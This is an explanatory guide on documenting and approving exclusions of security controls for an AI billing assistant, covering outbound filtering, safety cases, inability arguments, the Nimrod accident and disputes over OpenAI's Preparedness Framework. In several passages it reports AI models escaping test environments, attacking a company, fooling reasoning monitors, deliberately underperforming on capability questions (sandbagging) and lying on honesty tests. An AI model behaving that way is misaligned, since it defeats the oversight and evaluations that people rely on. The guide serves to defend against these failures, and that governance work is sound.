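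A diagram shows only the data flows its author knows about, so the deployer should also test it. One way is to create a fictional customer with a name that occurs nowhere else, ask the assistant about that customer for a day, and then search for the name. It should appear in the billing database and the assistant's own records. If it also appears in an error-reporting service or a supplier's dashboard, the diagram is missing a flow. The deployer can search only the systems it can access, so suppliers have to report on the rest.

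### Checking what another party has agreed to do

If a cloud provider's filter blocks the assistant's outbound traffic, that filter is an inherited control, and the deployer has to show that the provider operates it for this system.

Under PCI DSS, if a provider manages a customer's network security and gives no evidence that it meets the relevant requirements, those requirements are "not in place" for the customer. The customer needs to see which services the provider's assessment covered and whether the assessor examined those requirements, because the provider's being on a card company's list of compliant providers is not sufficient evidence that they were covered.

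The PCI Security Standards Council requires a written agreement in which the provider accepts responsibility for the card data it handles. This agreement is needed even if the provider has a certificate, and it does not prove that any control works. Customers must also keep a record of which requirements each party handles and which they share. The council warns that without a shared understanding, each party will inevitably assume that some requirement is the other's job, and perhaps nobody will meet it.

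Something like this seems to have happened between Anthropic and Irregular. A general assurance from either company that the environment was offline would not have helped, because both believed it was. The deployer should therefore ask the provider to state in writing who last attempted an outbound connection from the environment, from which machine, on what date, and with what result. It should also ask whether the provider relies on another company to block these connections.

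The deployer should then run its own test. Under PCI DSS, a provider that hosts several customers on shared systems must either give them evidence of penetration testing on the infrastructure they use or give them prompt access to test it themselves. A deployer can require the same choice in its contract. If the provider offers neither, the deployer is relying on an untested control, even if the contract promises isolation.

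### Alerting on traffic that should not exist

A test shows only that the environment was isolated when the test ran, and an administrator may open a connection an hour later. Continuous monitoring covers the period between tests. Isolation is unusually simple to monitor because nobody has to distinguish good traffic from bad. If the claim is that the assistant connects only to its model supplier, any attempt to connect elsewhere means that either the claim is wrong or something is trying to break the isolation.

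The alert should come from the network rather than from the agent's account of its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. A firewall log would have recorded the connections regardless of the model's reasoning.

The deployer should test the alert by making a forbidden connection on purpose and timing how long a person takes to respond. The assistant handles 2,000 queries a day, or about 80 an hour, so if a failure occurs on Friday evening and nobody responds to the alert until Monday, some 5,000 queries are exposed. Ending the session automatically would limit the damage.

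Even if the billing assistant passes all these tests, the deployer should not mark the outbound filter "not applicable", because a firewall that blocks every destination except one is itself a strict outbound filter. The accurate entry is "Applies. Implemented: the network blocks all outbound connections except to the model supplier", followed by the date of the last test. Only a system with no outside connection to block could justify the exclusion, and this assistant needs a connection to its supplier's model.

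## Writing the justification as a safety argument

The billing assistant's deployer now has a list of the database login's rights and the results of 160 attempted writes, all of which the database refused. It still has to explain why these results make human approval unnecessary for changes to the customer database. Engineers use a safety case for a similar task, convincing a regulator that a reactor or a signalling system is safe enough. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new defence, nuclear power and rail systems now need a safety case before certification.

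An exclusion makes a much smaller claim than "this reactor is safe", so its argument can fit on a page.

### Claims, context and evidence

Many engineers set out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began in a research project at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

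| Element | What it contains | Example for the billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | "The assistant cannot change any record in the customer database." |
| Context | Information that fixes what the claim covers | "The production assistant as configured on 13 November 2026" |
| Strategy | How smaller claims add up to the larger one | "Examine every login through which the assistant's tools reach the database." |
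| Assumption | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unproved | "The database enforces the rights it lists." |
| Justification | Why the writer chose this claim or strategy | "The database checks a login's rights whatever the wording of the query." |
| Solution | A reference to a piece of evidence | "Results of the 160 attempted writes" |

(GSN uses "justification" more narrowly than a statement of applicability does, where it means the whole reason for an exclusion.)

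The writer starts with the main claim and its context, picks a strategy, and splits the claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each of them directly. The billing assistant needs only two:

- its tools reach the customer database through one login;
- that login cannot change a record, either directly or by running a stored procedure.

The list of tools and credentials supports the first claim. The login's rights, the code of the stored procedures and the refused writes support the second. GSN represents the argument as shapes joined by arrows, but a numbered list is enough for one this small.

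A safety argument suits exclusions because an exclusion holds only in a particular context. SCSC warns writers not to assume that any claim has "universal validity". They have to state the context, which then applies to every smaller claim beneath it. If the context is the production assistant as it was on 13 November, a test run on a developer's machine in June does not belong in the argument. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* criticizes many safety cases for leaving their context and assumptions unstated, which forces engineers to work out informally what a change to the system affects.

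GSN also forbids loops, in which a claim ends up supporting itself. These are easy to miss in a list of controls. For example, one row might exclude human approval because staff can undo any change, while another excludes the ability to undo changes because an employee approves each one. Each reason sounds sensible alone, but together they leave the system with neither control.

SCSC is clear that using the notation does not make an argument true. It only makes a weak step easier to find.

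### Defeaters and the doubts that remain

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false. For example, a stored procedure that the assistant is allowed to run may update the date of a customer's last contact.
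- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The tester may have read the rights of the wrong login.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the conclusion follows. The login may have no write rights, while the ticket search reaches the same database through a second login that does.

SCSC warns that it is "all too easy" for reviewers to challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in how it is used in the argument. For example, a test in which 300 ordinary queries caused no write may be sound, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that no query could ever cause one.

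A defeater is most useful if it names a fact that somebody can check. The worry that the assistant "might somehow write" gives a reviewer nothing to look for, but the tester can read the code of a particular procedure to find out whether it updates a customer table.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) includes a systematic search for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to AI. The case is incomplete until the writer has investigated every defeater and either refuted it or accepted it as a residual doubt. If a defeater is true and serious, the deployer has to change the system or narrow the claim before the case can be complete.

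Residual doubts may concern the logic of the argument, the quality of the evidence, or a step that is valid in form but unsound in the system's setting. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds contextual doubt, which is doubt about outside conditions the developer does not control. Claims that a control does not apply to an agent usually involve a lot of contextual doubt, because an administrator can change the permissions on the agent's login after the test. Recording this doubt helps the deployer know what to monitor.

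### Arguing that the model could not do the harm

Some exclusions rest on the model's limited capabilities rather than on restricted permissions. They use an inability argument, which holds that a safeguard is unnecessary because the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer names several dangerous capabilities and shows that the model lacks each of them. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

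Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), develop a fuller version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They distinguish inability from two other arguments. A control argument holds that existing safeguards prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but consistently won't. A control argument cannot justify excluding a safeguard it relies on, so a deployer who cannot show inability has little left except a trustworthiness argument.

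The template requires the developer to do five things:

1. Describe who might do what harm with the model's help, and to whom. One example is a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
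2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the harm, such as exercises in which the model has to break into a mock system, and show that success at them predicts success in reality.
3. Set the score that would count as dangerous, ideally by measuring how people of different skill levels do on the same tasks.
4. Run the tests in every relevant arrangement, for instance with the model working alone and with a person using it as an assistant.
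5. Show that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

Bringing out the model's full ability is especially hard, because a better prompt might succeed where earlier ones failed. For the most serious threats, Goemans and colleagues recommend giving the model tools, trying many prompts and training it further on relevant examples until more effort brings little improvement. Independent reviewers should then read the records of the individual runs.

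The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it. Those models are now several generations old, so that judgement is not a reason to rule out sandbagging in a current one. The template suggests further training as a check, because it would be hard for a model to resist the training without revealing what it can do. This check can also fail if the training examples are poorly suited to the model.

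Another defeater is that testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model is bad at. A further one is that attackers may have training data that the testers lack, or know better techniques and keep them secret. The template allows for these hidden advantages by setting the danger score low enough to leave a margin.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that probabilities might be more accurate. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the argument needs seven claims to be true: that the scenarios, tasks, danger scores and test arrangements are adequate, that the testers made no serious errors, that they tried hard enough, and that the model did not sandbag. If each has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is

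0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

If the seven steps are not independent, the chance that they all hold could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby think no single measurement captures confidence in a case, so they look separately at the support for it, the challenges to it and the doubts that remain. The calculation is still useful because it shows that an argument can be fairly unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable.

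An inability argument also gets weaker with time. Its evidence covers one model with particular tools and prompts, and someone may find a better way to use that model soon after the test. Each new model also requires new evidence. In 2026, models that Anthropic was testing broke into the systems of real organisations, so an argument that those models are incapable of serious cyberattacks would not be credible, regardless of how earlier models scored in 2024.

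If the billing assistant's deployer left out protections for its internal network because the model "can't hack", it would need new evidence every time the supplier changed the model. It might also be unable to train a rented model further, and would then have to rely on the supplier's tests. The login's lack of write access is a much better basis for an exclusion, because it holds for any model.

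### The Nimrod safety case

Even a well-organized safety argument is worthless if its writer decided the conclusion in advance. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the accident, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and been ignited by a hot duct. The design flaws behind the fire had been in the aircraft for decades.

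A safety case should have found them. The manufacturer (BAE Systems) and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared one between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident.

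In his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many. Some hazards were in both groups, including the hazard of a fire at the hot duct, which the ministry's team later classed as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports.

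The safety case also contained false statements about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the regulator of British military flying, lists several:

- The case relied on a system to detect and put out fires in the area where this one started. There was no such system there.
- It stated that the hot duct was in use only while the engines started. Crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
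- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, the aircraft in operation had about one such leak a fortnight.

The first statement resembles a bad exclusion, because it dismissed a danger by citing a safeguard that nobody had checked for. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the claim could also have discouraged further thought about fires. People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected all three statements, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few people at the Nimrods' base knew it existed.

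An AI deployer can easily make the "safe anyway" mistake. If the billing assistant has run for a year without an incident, the person filling in the form may feel they are only recording what everybody knows, that the assistant is safe.

Haddon-Cave did not recommend abolishing safety cases. In a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called them "invaluable" if people use them properly and repeated what the review had recommended:

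- rename them "risk cases", as a reminder that they are for managing risk and should not assume safety;
- write them in-house instead of paying contractors;
- give the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role;
- keep one concise case for each type of aircraft throughout its life;
- make it succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

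He also warned about GSN itself. He had seen diagrams yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort. Since the notation starts from the claim that something is safe, it can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Excess paperwork is still a problem. In June 2026, ONR, the British nuclear regulator, announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it had replaced two guides for its inspectors with one, to cut unnecessary detail.

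The database administrator and a few employees who use the billing assistant every day should help write its record, because a consultant would not know about the procedure that updates the date of last contact.

### Confirmation bias

Some critics think better writing will not solve the problem. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook other evidence. This confirmation bias is the first problem in the list that *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes from Nancy Leveson, whom it calls probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, reporting that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

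A second complaint is that employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls this a "paperwork culture" and cites the Nimrod as an example.

One defender, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, replied to Leveson on a mailing list by citing a study in which confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies (Ladkin 2014, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*). This is a weak reply because the worst errors in the Nimrod case were not fallacies. The writers counted on a fire suppression system, which would have been reasonable if the aircraft had had one, but they didn't check. Bias does its harm when someone decides which facts to look up.

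Another message in the same thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, argues that assessors in civil aviation approach their work in much the same way, even though aircraft are certified differently. It adds that companies present the same arguments under both systems. If so, abolishing safety cases would not remove the bias. A deployer has the bias either way, and usually has a financial reason to want the exclusion as well.

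The most practical response is to search deliberately for defeaters, as Assurance 2.0 requires. The writer then has to look for reasons the argument might fail instead of collecting support for it. A writer who wants the exclusion can still list a few weak objections and rebut them, so someone else should supply the defeaters, preferably someone who gains nothing if the exclusion is approved.

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, accept that the worry about confirmation bias is credible. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only write the case after development is over. They also admit that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Much of it consists of interviews and accounts of individual projects. Some researchers think that detailed, prescriptive standards would be a better use of the effort. Writing exclusions this way has therefore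 not been proven to prevent harm. The reasons to do it anyway are that a one-page argument takes little effort to write and exposes gaps that a one-line justification would hide.

### The complete record for the approval control

The record below covers human approval before changes. The tests it cites follow the steps for checking the assistant's access, with each write attempted in a copy of the database.

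| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Human approval before changes |
| Status | Not applicable to the customer database. Separate entries cover the assistant's saved notes and its requests to outside websites. |
| Exact claim | No query from the assistant can add, alter or delete a record in the customer database. |
| Scope | The production assistant, its tools and the customer database, as configured on 13 November 2026. Excludes anything employees do with its answers. |
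| Reason type | The capability is absent, because a permission blocks it. |
| Control it depends on | Minimum rights for database logins, listed as applicable and implemented |
| Assumptions | (1) The database enforces the rights it lists. (2) The copy used for testing had the same logins, rights and stored procedures as the original. |
| Evidence | 9 November: list of the running assistant's tools and credentials, showing one login to this database. 10 November: list of that login's rights, taken from the database, showing no write rights. 12 November: 160 attempted writes with this login, all refused; the same commands worked with a login that has write rights. 13 November: 2,000 ordinary queries left customer records unchanged (evidence about accidents only). |
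| Defeaters considered | (1) A stored procedure might write. True on 10 November: one updated the date of last contact. Replaced on 11 November with a version that only reads; the tester then read the code of every procedure the login may run. (2) Another tool might use a second login. Refuted by the list of credentials. (3) The tester might have used the wrong login. Refuted: the copy's log names the assistant's login for all 160 attempts. |
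| Remaining doubt | An unknown flaw in the database software might let a query get round the login's rights. An administrator might grant a new right by mistake. |
| Owner | Head of billing |
| Review triggers | Any change to the login's rights or to a stored procedure it may run; a new tool or credential; a move to another database or a new version of the database software; any write recorded under this login |
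| If the claim is wrong | A mistake or a malicious ticket could change customers' balances without anyone approving it. The administrator disables the login, and staff compare customer records with the last good backup. The decision not to require the ability to undo changes to this database rests on the same claim and fails with it. |

The first defeater was true. Changing the date of last contact was harmless, but a deployer who relied only on the login's rights would have signed a false statement.

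Changing the model does not trigger a review, because no part of the claim depends on the model's capabilities or behavior.

The last row addresses a risk that is easy to miss when each control has a separate entry. The deployer has limited two controls, approval and the ability to undo changes, because of the same fact about one login. If that fact is false, the assistant can make changes that nobody approved, and the deployer may have no way to reverse them. It would be sensible to keep the database's ordinary backups regardless of the conclusion in the record, and to list in each record the others that rely on the same reason.

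The deployer originally wanted to write only "Agent is read-only". That line omits

- what the agent cannot change, so it seems to cover the saved notes as well;
- what stops it, which could be a database permission or a sentence in the prompt;
- which version of the system anyone examined, and when;
- the procedure that was changing customer records;
- the assumptions and the other control that the exclusion relies on;
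- what the testers looked for and what they could not rule out;
- whom to ask about it;
- which changes should reopen the decision;
- what could happen to customers if it is false, and which other exclusion would fail too.

A deployer with several hundred exclusions cannot and should not write all of them at this length. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. The deployer can rank its exclusions by the harm that would follow if each were false, and write the full record only for those near the top. If an office has no wireless networks, the record for excluding a wireless control needs only a one-sentence justification, the date of the last search for wireless equipment, and the name of the person who did the search.

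## Who approves an exclusion and who must be told

The record for the billing assistant's approval control lists the head of billing as owner but doesn't list anyone who approved the exclusion. The head of billing should not approve the exclusion, because an approval step would take up the department's staff time and the head of billing would benefit from avoiding it.

Laws and contracts handle this conflict of interest differently. Some let the organisation decide alone, some let it decide but require a record that outsiders can see, and some leave the decision to an outside authority.

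### Health data: the organisation decides alone

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle electronic health records for them. It calls some of its detailed measures "required" and others "addressable". Encrypting stored records is addressable, and so is logging users off automatically. For each addressable measure, the organisation

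1. assesses whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own environment;
2. implements it if so;
3. otherwise writes down why not, and adopts an equivalent measure if that is reasonable and appropriate.

The organisation may consider cost as well as its size, its technical set-up and the risks to the data. It may therefore skip a measure because it doesn't need it, has replaced it, or needs it but considers it too expensive. Nobody outside the organisation has to approve the reason, and the health department normally sees the reason only if it investigates.

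In January 2025, the department proposed to end the distinction and make nearly all the measures mandatory, because some organisations were treating "addressable" as "optional". This was the regulator's judgement, not a measured rate, but we would expect it if nobody reads the reasons. The proposal would also require a compliance audit at least once a year (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*).

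The distinction still stands because the department has delayed its projected final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the proposal has also moved from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* suggests that the department may be considering a narrower rule. Until the department decides, a hospital can still justify skipping an addressable measure with its own written reason.

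Making every measure mandatory would stop organisations from inventing reasons to exclude some, but it would also bind organisations that have good reasons. A small clinic, for example, would have to meet requirements written for large hospitals.

### Europe and US agencies: the organisation decides and keeps or files a record

The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether people are creditworthy. Article 6(3) lets a provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, declare that a listed system is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must do at least one of the following:

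- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under a listed use.

A listed system that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict whether they will pay their debts, is always high-risk, regardless of any justification.

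Under Article 6(4), the provider must write down its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service, and show it to national authorities on request. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, the European Commission proposed to drop registration but keep the written assessment, so a provider that relies on the exemption should check whether the amended Act still requires registration. Registration matters because an authority can find a registered claim without already suspecting the company that made it.

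A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A deployer that built its own system is probably the provider already. Answering staff questions about balances is not a listed use. But if the billing department starts asking the assistant which customers are creditworthy, the deployer has turned it into a high-risk system. The deployer can't then use the exemption, because judging whether a person is likely to pay is profiling.

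US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires safeguards such as testing and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, and gives an agency two ways out:

- It can determine that its particular use does not meet the definition.
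- Its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, if applying it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

The agency uses a determination to claim that the safeguards do not apply, and a waiver to set aside a safeguard that it acknowledges does apply. Separating these decisions improves on HIPAA, where the same written reason can serve for both. The agency must also report its waivers to the budget office. The weakness is that the chief AI officer works for the agency and is also responsible for promoting its use of AI.

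### Defence contracts: an outside authority decides

Companies that hold sensitive information for the US Defense Department must meet a list of NIST security requirements. Under the standard contract clause, a contractor that thinks one of them does not apply must send a written request to the contracting officer, who passes it to the department's chief information officer (CIO). The contractor may leave the requirement out only if the CIO's representative rules that it does not apply or accepts an equally effective alternative. The contractor can reuse a ruling in later contracts by giving the contracting officer a copy.

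This removes the conflict of interest, since the official who rules on the request saves nothing by granting it. But it causes delays, and the official has to rely largely on the contractor's own description of its system. A ruling can also become outdated. If the billing assistant's deployer got a ruling in March and connected a new tool in April, the copy it showed in its next contract would describe the system without that tool.

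### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest AI developers both write and apply their own safety rules. The law requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

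The first public dispute over the law came within weeks and concerned an exclusion. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published a safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a new coding model. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. For that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists several safeguards:

- security controls, for instance against theft of the model;
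- safeguards against misuse, if OpenAI releases the model to outside users;
- safeguards against misalignment, if OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally.

OpenAI held that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as sabotaging research or evading monitoring. It said they were needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a cyberattack.

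The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the allegation was wrong, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's table, in the column that describes the risk. The next column, which lists the safeguards, does not mention autonomy, so each side can use the table to support its case.

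OpenAI can argue that a safeguard exists to treat a risk. The only risk in that row that involves a model escaping control depends on autonomy, so without autonomy the safeguard would have nothing to treat. The same logic applies in ISO/IEC 27001, where a control is necessary only if it is needed to treat some risk. The framework also calls the items in the safeguards column "guidelines", though all three begin with "Require".

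Critics can reply that OpenAI stated its conditions where it wanted them. The misuse safeguards are for external deployment and the misalignment safeguards are for large-scale internal deployment, so a third condition would have belonged in the same place. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the documents ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also came to that conclusion, according to the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier outside review, had called the framework better than its predecessor but "underspecified".

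An appendix to the framework supports the critics. It lists claims OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. That claim would have almost no use if OpenAI needed those safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy.

The appendix also shows that the two sides disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to support that claim with evaluations and include it in a report on the safeguards. OpenAI's reading required such a report only if the model turned out to be autonomous.

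### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not yet have evidence of the long-range autonomy that such a scenario would require. It added that it had no robust evaluation or threshold for this ability and had to rely on substitutes, such as a public test of how well models work in a computer terminal. A spokesperson later told Fortune that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

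Other results in the system card are mixed:

- In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- A US government testing centre found that the model kept making progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours.
- The security company Irregular gave it a separate set of attacks that required planning over many stages, and it solved none.
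- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage may weaken safety arguments based mainly on inability. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities.

None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But when the evidence is mixed and no robust test exists, the accurate status is "not tested", and the safeguard should stay in force.

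OpenAI applied that principle to the model's hacking ability, which it treated as High because it could not rule that level out, even though it had no definitive proof that the model had reached it. For autonomy, however, it accepted the absence of evidence as sufficient. A deployer can make the same mistake without noticing, by requiring proof of danger before applying one control and proof of safety before excluding another. An approver can catch this by asking, for every exclusion, whether the evidence shows that the risk is absent or only fails to show that it is present.

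Applying the safeguard would also have been inconvenient for OpenAI. The company was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a report on internal deployment risks. It would have had to strengthen the monitoring, find another argument that the model was safe, or limit its own use of the model.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has faced this pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

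Gallagher describes a cruder exclusion by xAI, whose framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a standard honesty test. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project campaigns on these issues, so its account is not neutral, but a numerical limit leaves much less room for interpretation than OpenAI's table did.

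### What has happened since February

In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a model that did this clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

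These were later models, so the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same. But "our models lack this ability" can quickly stop being true. OpenAI relied on that reason for one model in February, and by July it could no longer do so for its newest models.

In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

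In September, the Midas Project made further allegations, this time about a separate policy that OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. In that policy, OpenAI promised to assign every new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no such tiers in the reports on the major models OpenAI had released since then. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied, and explained that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, however, that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. If a company has two overlapping sets of rules and each seems to leave a control to the other, the company can drop that control without ever declaring an exclusion.

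California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

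None of this settles whether OpenAI read its framework correctly in February. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a company releases a model. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company invited four organisations in November, including Apollo Research and the evaluator METR, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An assessor working inside the company could question an exclusion early, but OpenAI still chooses the assessors.

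### Separating the proposer from the approver

A deployer usually has no outside authority to approve an exclusion, so it has to create some independence internally. The simplest rule is that whoever proposes an exclusion may not approve it. The approver should not report to the proposer or share the budget that would pay for the control.

For the billing assistant, the head of billing could propose the exclusion and the head of information security could approve it. An exclusion is a claim of fact, so its approver needs to understand the evidence, and being in charge of the department does not help with that. Accepting a risk is a different decision, and ISO/IEC reasonably has risk owners accept any remaining risk.

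An approver also needs the power to refuse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, but the person who decides also has to get products released.

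In any company, a senior manager will sometimes need to overrule an approver. The deployer should then record the manager's name and change the status from "not applicable" to "risk accepted", because the manager has the authority to accept a risk, but overruling the approver doesn't show that the control doesn't apply.

A second reviewer costs time. Suppose the deployer has 40 exclusions, of which 5 have full records that take two hours each to check and 35 have short ones that take ten minutes. The review takes

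5 × 2 hours + 35 × 10 minutes ≈ 16 hours,

or two working days. That is affordable for most companies, though a very small one may have nobody else who understands the system and may have to pay an outsider.

The larger danger is that a reviewer signs without checking the evidence. QinetiQ, for example, approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports. A second signature like that can add confidence without any added scrutiny, so approvers should record what they personally checked. For the database exclusion, they might reread the login's rights and repeat ten of the 160 attempted writes.

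### Higher approval for more severe harm

The ranking by harm that determines which exclusions get a full record can also determine who approves each one, because a chief executive who had to approve all 40 would stop reading them.

| Harm if the exclusion is false | Example | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to repair | No wireless controls in an office without wireless | A colleague of the proposer who has checked the evidence |
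| Serious for some customers, but repairable | No human approval before changes to the customer database | The head of information security |
| Severe, permanent or affecting many people | No outbound filter on an agent that can read 100,000 accounts | An executive responsible for customer data, after a review by someone outside the company |

OpenAI's framework has a similar gradation. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, while models at the Critical level, the highest, also need them during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for the Critical level.

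Tiers slow down the most important decisions, and they give the proposer a reason to understate the harm. If calling a leak "serious" instead of "severe" saves three weeks and an outside review, some proposers will call it serious. Somebody else should choose the tier and, as with risk scores, do so assuming that the reason for the exclusion is false. Otherwise the proposer can argue that the harm is minor because the assistant is read-only, and then get that same claim approved through the easier process.

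Tiers also don't reflect the combined harm from several minor exclusions that depend on the same fact, such as the permissions of one database login. The deployer should place those exclusions together in the tier that fits that harm.

### Applying the control when the rule is unclear

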